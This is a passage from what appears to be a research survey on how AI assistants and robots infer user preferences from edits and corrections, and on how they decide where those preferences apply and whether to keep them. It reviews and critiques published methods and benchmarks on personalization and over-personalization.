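Roboticists have the same problem when people correct a robot by hand. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and someone pushes it closer to the table, tilting the cup by accident. A robot that learns from everything that changed will infer that the person likes tilted cups. In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018) had the robot attribute each correction to the single feature that changed most and leave its estimates of the person's other preferences unchanged. In their user study, people taught the robot better this way than when it updated every feature at once, especially if the task required changes to several features.

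The coactive learning algorithm described earlier updates every feature at once. If its features included length and the number of pleasantries, the manager's deletion would reduce the weight on both, and later emails would become shorter in parts the manager hadn't edited. Attributing the deletion to pleasantries alone would prevent this.

Telling which feature of a text has changed most is harder. The manager's draft to Martin had 20 words and one pleasantry, and the deletion removed seven words and the pleasantry. Length changed more in raw counts, but pleasantries changed more in proportion, falling by 100% while length fell by 35%. A developer has to decide how to compare the two before the assistant sees any edits, and that decision determines what the assistant learns.

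The method also relies on people fixing one thing at a time. That suits someone guiding a robot, who can push again a second later, but a person revising an email may change its greeting, length and tone in one pass. The simulated users in Gao and colleagues' experiments edited for up to six qualities at once, and a learner that attributed each edit to only one quality would need at least six edits to learn the full set. CIPHER's most common failure was already missing part of what the user wanted, and a strict one-feature rule could make that worse. The rule would fit Misra and colleagues' weak user better, because that user acts on only a few preferences in each edit.

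### Keeping every rule that fits

Programming by example avoids choosing a rule so early. A user shows a program what to do in one or two cases, and the program looks for rules that would have produced the same results. *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2003) applies this to repetitive text editing. Its system, SMARTedit, often needs only one or two demonstrations and keeps a compact record of every procedure consistent with them. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) does the same for spreadsheet columns and ranks the programs that fit the examples, with simpler ones first. The system applies the top-ranked rule but keeps the others in case it is wrong.

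Suppose the assistant kept four rules after the manager's first deletion. The manager then deletes the opening of the next supplier draft, "I trust you are well", but keeps the opening of the one after that, "The samples arrived yesterday".

| Rule | Fits the first deletion | Fits the second deletion | Fits the sentence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete this exact sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete opening pleasantries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
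| Delete whatever follows the greeting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete everything except requests | Yes | Yes | No |

After three emails, only one rule is left, and the assistant didn't have to guess it at the start. CIPHER would have stored a single description after the first email. If that description was "concise", the second deletion would have seemed to confirm it.

Strict elimination is too harsh for real edits, though. In spreadsheet work, an example is normally exactly what the user wants. But a manager who deletes pleasantries nine times in ten will eventually leave one in, and strict elimination would then discard the correct rule. The rule has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten drafts that contain pleasantries. A learner could instead lower the probability of each rule that an edit contradicts, as in the earlier Bayesian calculations.

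A second obstacle is that nobody has a language for describing writing style comparable to the small programming language that a spreadsheet tool searches. The tool's designers know which rules it can consider. A language model could propose ten explanations of an edit and rank them, but the right one may not be on the list. Ranking also depends on judgements like those behind a prior. Ranking the rules in the table by how simple they are to carry out, for example, would put "Delete this exact sentence" first, although it is wrong. Keeping several rules helps because a poor first choice then does less lasting damage.

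### Filtering out content before describing an edit

The filter in DoubleAgents keeps edits to format and style and ignores edits to content, which narrows the possible interpretations before the assistant records anything. In Long and colleagues' walkthrough, the organiser corrects the date format and also adds that his advisor recommended the speaker. The filter should discard this addition. Otherwise the assistant might tell every later speaker that the advisor had recommended them, which would be a worse mistake than any misjudged pleasantry. However, the filter may also miss a habit of mentioning whoever made the recommendation.

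The filter applies only to emails. DoubleAgents also learns from edits to its plans, such as removing two people from a list of speakers to contact, and the prompt for plan edits has no such restriction. This makes sense because a user who edits a plan is correcting its content.

The filter removes none of the candidate explanations for the deleted pleasantry, since "shorter", "less formal", "no opening pleasantries" and "not this phrase" are all matters of style. The form of the record helps more, because an entry stating that the user deleted "I hope this email finds you well" from a note to a supplier doesn't commit the assistant to any one explanation. A model that later reads it next to a second deletion can still work out what the two have in common. But the model has to interpret the record again for every draft, and it may not reach the same answer each time.

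Long and colleagues did not test the filter separately. Their technical evaluation covered how well the system chose scheduling rules and recognised unusual requests. In a two-day study with ten people, one participant said their changes to greetings, closings and phrasing had carried over and they had edited less the second time. The system also reused email templates and explicit rules from the first day, so it isn't clear how much of this came from the recorded edits.

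### When the stored version loses its condition

Even if a model's description is accurate, it can become too general when a memory system stores it. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with rules of the form "does this only under that condition". For example, an invented character, Sylas, draws elaborate maps only right after a negotiation. The memory system reads a short essay containing the rule and several unrelated facts. A language model then uses the stored memories to answer a question, such as whether Sylas would draw a map after meditating. If the system has kept only "Sylas draws elaborate maps", the model is likely to answer yes.

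In the manager's case, "leaves out pleasantries when writing to suppliers" would be shortened to "leaves out pleasantries". The assistant would then write curt emails to clients even though it had inferred the preference correctly.

Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems, including Mem0, on an easy and a hard set of 100 questions each. The easy essays state the rule in one sentence, while the hard ones spread it over three separate sentences and never use words such as "if" or "only when". All four systems compressed the hard essays too much, losing or altering details the answers depended on. Sometimes they kept a vague trace of the condition. For example, when a character built clockwork figures only if his motivation was at least eight out of ten, the system kept the figures and a link with motivation but lost the threshold.

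The hard set is closer to learning from edits, because a user's edits never state the condition either. An overgeneral memory is also harder to detect from the overall score on this set. A system that dropped every condition and always answered yes would get 32 of the easy questions and 49 of the hard ones right, so its score on the hard set would look like guessing.

Using more capable language models inside the memory systems generally did not improve the results. Retrieving more memories helped little when the summary had left out a condition, because the system had never stored it. Keeping the full text avoids this problem and did comparatively well on conditional rules. It did worse when the answer depended on combining facts from several conversations, as an assistant must do when the evidence for a preference is scattered across many edited emails.

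Garg and colleagues used invented people and pets and wrote the evidence for every rule into the essays. But an assistant that learns from edits first has to infer when a preference applies, so its descriptions could be too general even if it never lost a condition it had inferred.

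## How does a learner decide where a preference applies?

Suppose the manager has now deleted the opening pleasantry from several supplier emails and kept it in several client emails. The assistant must first work out from this record that the choice depends on the kind of recipient, not the email's length or the day of the week. It must then judge whether the preference suits the email it is writing. If Martin's father has died and the manager asks for a note of condolence, the manager won't want that note to be brisk, even though they still prefer brisk emails to suppliers.

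An assistant can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. CIPHER does the first only indirectly, by reusing the descriptions it stored with similar past contexts, and it has no step for the second. Gao and colleagues' summarization test showed that ignoring context isn't a safe fallback.

### Finding the context that matters

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the first job with 756 interaction histories, each containing eight past conversations and a new request. A language model played the user, naming a relevant person, place or object in its opening request and then criticising the assistant's answers until they met a hidden preference. One simulated researcher wanted classical methods in papers with Dr. Chen, after earlier disagreements, and computational methods in papers with Dr. Park, who had argued for them. When a new request mentioned either collaborator, the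 tested model had to infer what the researcher would want.

The histories are split equally into three types. In consistent histories, at least one past conversation has the same context and preference as the new request. Contrasting histories also include a different context in which the user wanted the opposite. Changed histories also include an earlier conversation in the same context in which the user wanted the opposite.

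The preferences had about three parts on average. Kim and colleagues therefore measured precision (how many of the parts a model named were correct, as a share) and recall (the share of the true parts that it named). None of the ten models reached 50% precision or 65% recall. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for five of the models and for the average of all ten.

| Model | Consistent | Contrasting | Changed | All | Only relevant conversations supplied |
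|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 48.3 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 49.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 43.0 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 28.6 | 52.5 |
| Average of ten | 42.1 | 39.9 | 47.4 | 43.2 | 66.6 |

For the last column, the researchers removed every past conversation that did not share the new request's preference. This raised the average from 43 to 67, which closed about two fifths of the gap to a perfect score. Finding the right context was therefore a large part of the problem, but less than half of it. Writing the responses was not the obstacle, since nine of the ten models scored between 8.7 and 9.7 out of 10 when Kim and colleagues gave them the true preference.

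Surprisingly, most models did best on changed preferences. Kim and colleagues found that models rely most on recent conversations, and in these histories the current preference always comes after the old one. A model that only followed the latest conversations would therefore appear to notice change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the two best models overall, did better on consistent histories. Average scores were lowest on contrasting histories, such as one from a manager who is brisk with suppliers and warm with clients.

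Kim and colleagues also read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 drew on the wrong context in 86% of them, which is like opening a supplier email the way the manager opens client emails. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 40%. In another 50%, it barely used the history and inferred the preference from the new request or common sense.

Edits would in some ways be harder to learn from than CUPID's conversations. Each conversation has a single relevant factor, which the user names at the start. An email has a recipient, a subject, a length and a time of day, and nothing shows which of them matters. If all the manager's supplier emails are short requests and all the client emails are long updates, the edits fit "brisk with suppliers" and "brisk in short requests" equally well. Only a long email to a supplier or a short request to a client could distinguish the two. CUPID's users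 also explain what is wrong with a draft, which the manager doesn't do.

The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

An assistant can also apply a preference too narrowly. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested this with simulated users who revealed a preference in one area and later asked about another. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may want similar cleaning products. All seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did worse on these extended preferences than on the ones the user had revealed. Adding a sentence that reminded the models to consider the user's past preferences improved the results. With this reminder, five models did better on extended preferences than they had on revealed ones without it, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did not.

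It isn't obvious that a model should extend a preference in this way. A language model decided which extensions were reasonable, and a real buyer of eco-friendly cosmetics may not care what is in the floor cleaner. The reminder could also do harm elsewhere, because a model that looks harder for places to apply a preference will probably apply it more often where the user doesn't want it.

### Separating the person from the episode

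An assistant could store a preference's scope as a list of conditions, such as "no pleasantries for suppliers". *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that each person has stable traits, which lead to different preferences in different *episodes*, meaning particular conversations or tasks. A manager who values efficiency might skip pleasantries with a supplier who only has to confirm a date, but keep them with a client because friendly clients reply sooner. An assistant that had learned this trait could make a sensible guess about a kind of recipient it had never seen.

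EpiPersona learns from choices between two responses, not from edits. A language model turns each choice into a list of numbers meant to capture the reason behind it. The system compresses each list and replaces the result with the nearest entry in a *codebook*, a limited set of patterns that all users share. The entries matched to a person's choices form that person's stable profile. A model then combines the profile with the current episode and either describes what the person will want or scores the candidate responses.

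The descriptions improve predictions only slightly. Zhang and colleagues gave them to a language model and had it predict people's choices in two collections of chatbot conversations. On PRISM, which covers values and controversial topics, the model was right 59.4% of the time with the descriptions and 56.3% of the time without any information about the person. On Chatbot Arena, the figures were 66.1% and 64.4%. The test included only people who were not in the training data.

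Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one component at a time to measure its contribution. Accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.6% without the codebook and to 58.0% without the step that infers reasons. These differences are hardly larger than the margins of error, which are over a point on each figure. No ablation kept the learned profile and removed the current episode, so they don't show whether combining the two helps.

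The nearest comparison used written profiles. A stable profile gave 57.5% accuracy on PRISM and 64.1% on Chatbot Arena. When a model used that profile to predict what the person would want in the current episode, accuracy fell to about 57.0% on PRISM and to between 61.0% and 62.5% on Chatbot Arena, although the paper describes this step as a minor improvement.

The system's handling of unfamiliar episodes is better evidence for the split. When the current conversation was unlike a person's earlier ones, EpiPersona's accuracy fell by 0.043, while the accuracy of two methods using written profiles fell by 0.178 and 0.144. A profile free of episode-specific detail should behave like this, although the methods also differ in other ways. A practical drawback is that the manager could read and correct a written preference such as "no pleasantries for suppliers", but not a codebook entry.

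### Training a model to respect a stated boundary

If the user states where a preference applies, a developer can train the model to respect that limit. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found that models given feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in the prompt also changed their behaviour in tasks the feedback did not cover. Their training method, C3PO, would handle "no opening pleasantries in emails to suppliers" as follows.

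1. GPT-4 writes requests to which the feedback applies, such as requests for emails to suppliers.
2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, such as a request for an email to a client about a supplier. An existing dataset provides unrelated requests.
3. The model answers all of these requests, then revises its answers to the first group so that they follow the feedback.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers in the first group and to keep giving its original answers in the other two.

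The training objective is L = L_in + λ₁L_out + λ₂L_near. L_in falls as the model comes to favour the revised answers over the originals. L_out and L_near rise if the model becomes less likely to give its old answers to unrelated requests and near misses, respectively, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two terms. The near misses are the most useful for learning scope, because the model learns from them where the preference stops applying.

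Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B with 100 pieces of feedback. The table's middle column shows how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied (on a scale from −1 to 1). The last column shows how much its behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply (on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
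| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on the first group only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Both prompts told the model to use the feedback only where it was relevant. Asking the model to first reason about whether the feedback was relevant halved the unwanted changes, but it also made the model follow the feedback less where it did apply. C3PO achieved a much better balance between avoiding unwanted changes and following relevant feedback.

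C3PO enforces a boundary that GPT-4 has already drawn from the user's words. Suppose the assistant saw the manager's first deletion and wrote "no opening pleasantries", without mentioning suppliers. GPT-4 would wrongly include emails to clients among the cases where the preference applies, and training would teach the model to leave opening pleasantries out of them.

Later work on written feedback has focused more on improving answers than on limiting where feedback applies. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a model that learns which comments go with which kinds of response, so it can train on bad responses as well as good ones. *More Than a Score* (2026) contrasts an approach like C3PO, which builds artificial preference data and limits changes in unrelated contexts, with recent methods that combine written critiques with numerical rewards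 during training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when they are wrong.

### Judging whether a known preference suits the task

Many systems now place stored preferences at the start of the prompt instead of training a model for each user. The model must then decide which preferences apply to each new task. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this decision. Both give the model a correct statement of each preference, so they measure how well it applies preferences, not how well it could infer them from edits.

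In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked models to write formal messages, such as a letter to a tax official about a discrepancy. Each of ten invented users had five preferences about style, including tone, emojis and nicknames. Only some suited a given message. In the tax letter, bold type would be acceptable but jokes would not. Three annotators decided which preferences suited each message, and the benchmark includes only cases on which they all agreed.

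Models often applied unsuitable preferences. One model opened a message to an insurance agent with "It's Rambo here!" because the user liked that nickname. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.48% of the preferences it should have left out, almost the same as its rate for suitable ones. Yoon and colleagues then tried prompting models to use only the preferences appropriate to the task.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the selective prompt | Suitable preferences applied | With the selective prompt |
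|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the models that follow suitable preferences best also misapply unsuitable ones most. Comparisons across models support this only weakly. The four models in the table applied suitable preferences at almost the same rate, yet their rates of misapplication ranged from 41% to 86%. Across all ten models, the correlation between the two rates is 0.49, but it drops to 0.07 without Mistral 7B, which applied few preferences of either kind. Comparisons within a model support the claim better, since turning on step-by-step reasoning raised both rates in two model families.

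The results with the selective prompt also strongly suggest that these models can tell which preferences are unsuitable. With one added instruction, Gemini 3 Pro went from worst to best of the four at leaving out unsuitable preferences, and lost less than four points on suitable ones. Its high score without the instruction may mainly reflect a tendency to treat a stored preference as an order unless told otherwise. The cases were also clear-cut by design. Deciding whether to open an email to a familiar supplier with a pleasantry takes much finer judgement than deciding whether to joke with a tax official.

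Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, tested cases in which the request gives no clue about whether a preference applies. Each of their 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the circumstances. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. The user has plenty of credit on a wristband in the first version, but only enough for the self-service urn in the second. The right answer follows the preference in the first version and sets it aside in the second.

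Models picked suitable replies for both versions in 24% to 66% of pairs when choosing from four ready-made options, but in only 4% to 18% when writing their own. Claude Opus 5 chose best, at 66%, but wrote suitable replies in just 9% of pairs. GPT-6 Astra chose suitable replies in 58% of pairs and wrote them in 18%. When writing, models usually failed by following the preference in both versions, which they did in 71% to 92% of pairs.

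The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. For the written replies, Lu and colleagues excluded pairs in which the model offered one suggestion that followed the preference and another that didn't, and another language model judged the rest. Some of the failures are debatable. In the coffee example, Opus 5 chose the urn coffee from the ready-made replies, but when writing freely it told the user to "Skip the urn" and go to another shop later. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure to respect the circumstances, but someone who really drinks only hand-poured coffee might be grateful for the advice.

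Lu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which distinguished whether a preference was true from whether it applied. It raised GPT-6 Astra's success at writing suitable replies from 18% to 27%, a much smaller improvement than the best in BenchPreS. This may be because most people know that jokes don't belong in a tax letter, whereas the coffee example requires the model to work out what the wristband implies. An assistant that learns from edits will face cases like those in BenchPreS, such as dropping emojis from a formal report, and cases like those in PairPref, such as noticing that Martin's flood calls for a different opening.

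Searching the memory by topic can't solve the second kind. A classifier given only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both versions of 99.4% of pairs. It couldn't tell the versions apart because they differed only in the circumstances.

### Why do models apply preferences where they shouldn't?

One explanation is that a model's output is biased towards text already in the prompt. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who asks for a gift for a cat. The user's stored preferences concern lively reunions, so words such as "reunion" and "lively" become more probable as the model writes its answer, and its suggestions shift towards a party. On this account, an assistant that has stored the preference "brisk and direct" might write a curt condolence note because those words are in its prompt.

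This can't be the whole explanation, because the models Feng and colleagues tested also failed when they had nothing to write. Given one preference and one request, they had to classify the preference as something to ignore, to use as support or to follow fully. People recognised 86% of the irrelevant preferences. The four models recognised between 6% and 38%. (Feng and colleagues also report that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but on this test the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst.)

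Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, propose a second explanation, that asking a model for an answer biases it towards applying preferences before it starts writing. They tested four open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters on BenchPreS and RPEval, the benchmark that Feng and colleagues built.

When Jang and colleagues asked models only to decide whether each preference applied, the models did fairly well. On BenchPreS, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences. But when it wrote the message instead, its text strongly reflected those same preferences, with a leakage score of 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Asking for a message after the decision could also make the decision worse. Ministral 3 8B correctly rejected 84% of unsuitable preferences when asked only to decide, but 19% when asked to decide and then write the message.

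To measure the bias, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the labels "apply" and "suppress" at the moment of decision:

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress).

They calculated s under three instructions: to give only decisions, to give decisions followed by the sentence "Task completed.", and to give decisions followed by a real answer. The model never wrote the part after the decisions, so any change in s came from the instruction alone.

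On BenchPreS, s rose by between 1.3 and 5.2, depending on the model, when the model was due to write an answer. It changed by less than 0.5 in either direction when the model was due to write the fixed sentence. Because s is a logarithm of odds, Ministral 3 14B's rise of 2.4 multiplies the odds of applying a preference by about 11, which would raise a 10% probability to 56%. The models were still about as good at ranking suitable preferences above unsuitable ones, but they became more likely to apply both kinds.

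This is stronger evidence than a single example about a cat, and it fits the gap between choosing and writing in PairPref, but it doesn't explain everything either. For Gemma 4 31B on BenchPreS, having to state a decision before writing cut leakage from 9.4 to 1.8, even though the decision was biased. For Qwen3.5 27B, leakage fell from 9.5 to 3.1. So the biased decisions that Jang and colleagues measured can't account for most of what these two models leaked in ordinary writing. Attraction to the prompt could account for some of it, or the models may not consider whether a preference is suitable unless asked. For the two smaller models, stating a decision reduced leakage much less.

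Both explanations suggest that the model should decide which preferences apply in a separate step, before it writes the answer. Jang and colleagues had the model label each preference in one call, then write the answer in a second call that included the labels. The table compares leakage scores with and without this separate step. In the last column, the model had to infer the preferences from earlier conversation.

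| Model | BenchPreS | RPEval, preferences stated | RPEval, preferences implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.3 → 2.7 | 8.1 → 4.5 | 6.9 → 6.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 9.0 → 3.3 | 8.2 → 5.0 | 7.3 → 6.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 9.5 → 1.8 | 8.9 → 4.8 | 6.2 → 5.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.4 → 1.1 | 8.3 → 5.2 | 6.8 → 4.9 |

Subtracting the average bias from s before the model decides also helped, raising Ministral 3 8B's rate of correct rejections on BenchPreS from 15% to 71%. But the developer has to estimate the correction for each model and kind of task, and needs access to the model's internal probabilities.

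Feng and colleagues pay more attention to how the user phrased the request. Their method, RP-Reasoner, considers several things the user might want, only some of which use the stored preferences. For each one, a language model writes the request that such a user would have made. The method ranks the possibilities by how well these requests match the real one, and combines this ranking with another based on what the user is likely to want in general. If the manager had wanted the usual brisk style for Martin, "write to Martin about his delivery" would have been a more natural request than "tell Martin how sorry I am about his father." On RPEval, RP-Reasoner raised the share of requests in which the model handled every preference correctly from 1% to 24%, a large gain that still left errors in about three quarters of requests.

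Deciding separately whether a preference applies helped least when the models had to infer the preferences from conversation, and an assistant that has only the manager's edits is in a similar position. Writing the preference down first, as CIPHER does, should make the decision easier if the description includes the right condition.

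## How does a learner decide whether to keep or discard a preference?

CIPHER stores a description after a single edit and never tests it. Other systems require more evidence before relying on a preference, but the kind of evidence varies. PROSE, the method that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared with CIPHER, scores each inferred preference against the user's earlier writing. PREFINE, which Yoon and colleagues tested on their benchmark of booking assistants, accepts a description only if it fits everything the user has done so far. CineAssist, a tool for designing video shots described in *Designing with Cinematic Language* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), waits for the user to repeat a choice. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) made a robot arm learn less from a correction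 that none of its known features explained.

| Rule | What counts as support | What weakens or removes a preference | Evidence for the rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | Earlier texts that show the preference | A low average score across those texts | A gain of 1.7 points |
| PREFINE | A fit with all recorded choices | A new description replaces the old one | A large gain over unchecked descriptions |
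| CineAssist | The same choice in a similar task | Repeated opposite choices | No separate test |
| Bobu and colleagues | A correction that known features explain | Later corrections in the other direction | Less unwanted learning in a 12-person study |

### Scoring a preference against earlier writing

PROSE learns from texts that the user writes independently, not from edits. When the user supplies a new text, a language model attempts the same task, compares its draft with the user's version, and revises its description of what the user wants. It then drafts again from the revised description, repeating the process until the draft matches the user's text, the description stops changing, or five rounds have passed.

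PROSE then verifies the descriptions. It splits them into components, such as "use emojis", and a language model scores each one against the user's earlier texts for similar tasks. The score runs from −2 to 2, depending on how strongly the text confirms the component. PROSE drops any component whose average score falls below a threshold.

The researchers chose that threshold by trial for each language model, settling on 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Suppose "no opening pleasantries" scores 2 against one earlier email and 0 against two others, for an average of 0.67. PROSE would keep the preference with GPT-4o, whose threshold was 0.5, and drop it with Qwen2.5-72B, whose threshold was 0.75.

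Refinement added 14.8 percentage points over a version that inferred preferences from the user's text alone, on a scale from 0% (no preferences) to 100% (the user's true preferences). Verification added only 1.7 points, which is no larger than the standard error of either score in the comparison.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found in the logs that verification correctly removed components, including generic ones such as "be concise and direct" and ones that fitted a single passage, such as "include personal details about characters". But these components rarely contradicted the true preferences. The generic ones mostly described what the model would have done anyway, and the model did not apply the over-specific ones when they were irrelevant to the task. Removing them therefore shortened the prompt without changing the drafts much.

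That explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that the test understated the harm unverified preferences can do. The quality score considered only the true preferences, so an extra, unwanted one lowered the score only if it interfered with one of them. The simulated users also had fixed preferences and followed them in every text, so there were no passing wishes for verification to filter out. A manager who cuts a pleasantry because of a flood, by contrast, has a passing wish. The assistant normally includes the sentence, so a mistaken "no opening pleasantries" preference would change every email it wrote.

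Sixteen people compared drafts from different methods and preferred PROSE combined with example texts to CIPHER in 92% of comparisons, but this tested the whole method, not the verification step alone. PROSE also used about six times as many tokens as a simpler version that made one attempt without verification.

### Accepting only what fits the history

PREFINE keeps one short description of the user and reconsiders it after every session. A language model first proposes a new description based on the old one and the latest session. A second prompt has the model check the proposal against the full record. The description must have enough evidence behind it, do more than restate one choice, be useful for future decisions and hold over time. If it fails, the model uses the feedback to revise it, up to five times. An accepted description replaces the previous one.

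In one of the paper's examples, the user rents a compact car and the model proposes the preference "prefers compact cars". This fails the check because it is based on one session and only repeats the choice. The revised version, "prefers budget-friendly options", passes because it also fits the user's six earlier sessions.

The benchmark's single-occurrence questions, in which the needed value appears only once in the history, most closely resemble learning from one edit. Without context from the current session, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 48.1 on these questions when it read the whole history and 76.2 when it used PREFINE's description instead. For values that appeared repeatedly, PREFINE raised the score from 52.7 to 82.3.

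Yoon and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives average F1 scores for three smaller models, again without context from the current session.

| What the model used | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole history | 29.7 |
| A description, with no checks or revisions | 21.5 |
| A description after five unchecked revisions | 13.4 |
| A checked description, with up to one revision | 55.7 |
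| A checked description, with up to five revisions | 57.9 |
| A checked description, with up to ten revisions | 57.1 |

Descriptions were worse than the raw history until the model checked them, and revising them without a check made them even worse. A single checked revision produced nearly all the benefit.

This result is compatible with PROSE's, even though refinement helped a great deal there and verification barely at all, because refinement in PROSE already includes a check. After each change, the model redrafts the text and compares the result with what the user wrote. PREFINE's unchecked revisions had no such comparison, so nothing corrected a bad description. Both experiments suggest that rethinking a preference helps when the model can compare it with the user's behaviour.

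Some of PREFINE's gain probably comes from better wording instead of the removal of false preferences. In a sample of 575 rejected descriptions, 64% had too little evidence or were too specific. A description such as "Prefers compact cars" may be true but too specific to help an assistant choose a flight.

The check is easier to make with these data than it would be with edits. The data consist of bookings and device settings, which either have a given value or don't, and the target preference is always dominant. The right answer was to leave the value blank in at most 50 of the 1,944 single-occurrence questions. An assistant that learns from edits would meet far more choices that it should ignore. Even so, 79 of PREFINE's 459 final descriptions (17%) contradicted the preference that the history supported.

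PREFINE's check is also least useful at the beginning, when the history is short. In the earliest sessions, the model eventually accepted 84% of its descriptions. In a second example from the paper, the model inferred from one search for films with a rating of 6 that the user "accepts modest options rather than top-tier ones". Later sessions happened to support this.

A short history of edits rules out very few possible preferences. A preference that fits the history well is supported by it only if the history includes cases where the user's edits could have contradicted that preference.

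### Waiting for the user to repeat a choice

When CineAssist has only a short history of a user's choices, it avoids drawing general conclusions from them. The system helps people turn a vague aim, such as making a character seem lonely, into choices about framing, lighting and camera movement. When the user picks one option over another or changes a setting, it records the comparison along with its context. For example, a user who wants to convey loneliness in a picture of one person in a large room might prefer empty space around the figure to a centred composition. CineAssist doesn't treat this as a general liking for empty space.

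Each recorded preference has one of five states. It begins as *observed*. If the user makes the same choice in similar tasks, the preference becomes *tentative* and then *corroborated*. Opposing choices make it *contradicted*, then *retired* if they continue. The system suggests only corroborated preferences, and the user decides whether to apply each one.

This handles the ambiguity of a single edit sensibly, since one deletion would remain an observation and change nothing. But He and colleagues don't say how many observations each transition requires. A system that corroborates a preference after two choices would behave very differently from one that requires six.

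Six experts each completed five video tasks with CineAssist. For each of six new images, they then compared a video made using their learned preferences with one made without them. He et al. report a preference-match accuracy of 77.8%, which would correspond to 28 of 36 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to 88%, but each expert's six judgements are not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater.

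The study compares only having learned preferences with having none, so it doesn't test the five states. A system that treated every first choice as a lasting preference might have done just as well. Over five tasks, a preference also had little chance to be corroborated, let alone contradicted enough to be retired. A useful test would compare CineAssist with an otherwise identical version that suggested preferences after one observation, and count how often users rejected the suggestions.

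The recommendation system in *SAGER* (2026) applies similar caution to removing preferences. Its prompt instructs the language model to weaken a preference only if a new choice clearly contradicts it, and to favour reinforcing preferences over weakening them. This also protects mistaken preferences, which may survive for a long time by accumulating weak support. Under Bayes' rule, an observation nine times as likely if the preference is false should carry as much weight as one nine times as likely if it is true.

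### Learning less from an unexplained correction

The rules so far measure how well a preference fits the evidence, but Bobu and colleagues ask whether any of the available preferences fits it. A robot might have features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from a person. If someone pushed its arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their clothes, a standard learner would still pick whichever known feature fitted best, and might conclude that the person cares about the laptop.

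Their method relies on a confidence parameter, β, which is unrelated to the β in the earlier formulas. If a preference assigns a cost to every possible movement, the robot assumes that

P(movement) is proportional to exp(−β × cost).

When β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, they choose the best movement more reliably. If there are only two movements and one is better by one unit, a person with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with a β of 3 picks it 95% of the time.

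Many systems fix β in advance and so assume that some known preference explains the person's behaviour reasonably well. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β together with the preference. If one preference explains the movement, that preference gets a high probability and a high β. If none does, β is low for all of them, and the robot's beliefs hardly change.

Twelve people tested this by guiding the arm as it carried a cup. In one task they avoided the laptop, which the robot's model included, and ten of the twelve demonstrations produced a high β for the correct preference. The other two came too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all twelve, its best estimate of β fell from 100 to about 1, but it still identified the correct preference. In another task people kept the cup away from their bodies. The robot assigned a low β to every preference, and this pattern was clearer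 when it combined all twelve demonstrations.

These two tasks show how an inconsistent user differs from an incomplete model. An inconsistent user's corrections vary around a preference the learner can represent, so the right preference becomes clearer with more data. If the learner lacks the relevant feature, more data shows that none of its explanations fit well. The learner usually can't tell the two cases apart from one correction, because either could produce a low β.

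For corrections made while the arm is moving, the robot needs a faster estimate. It compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

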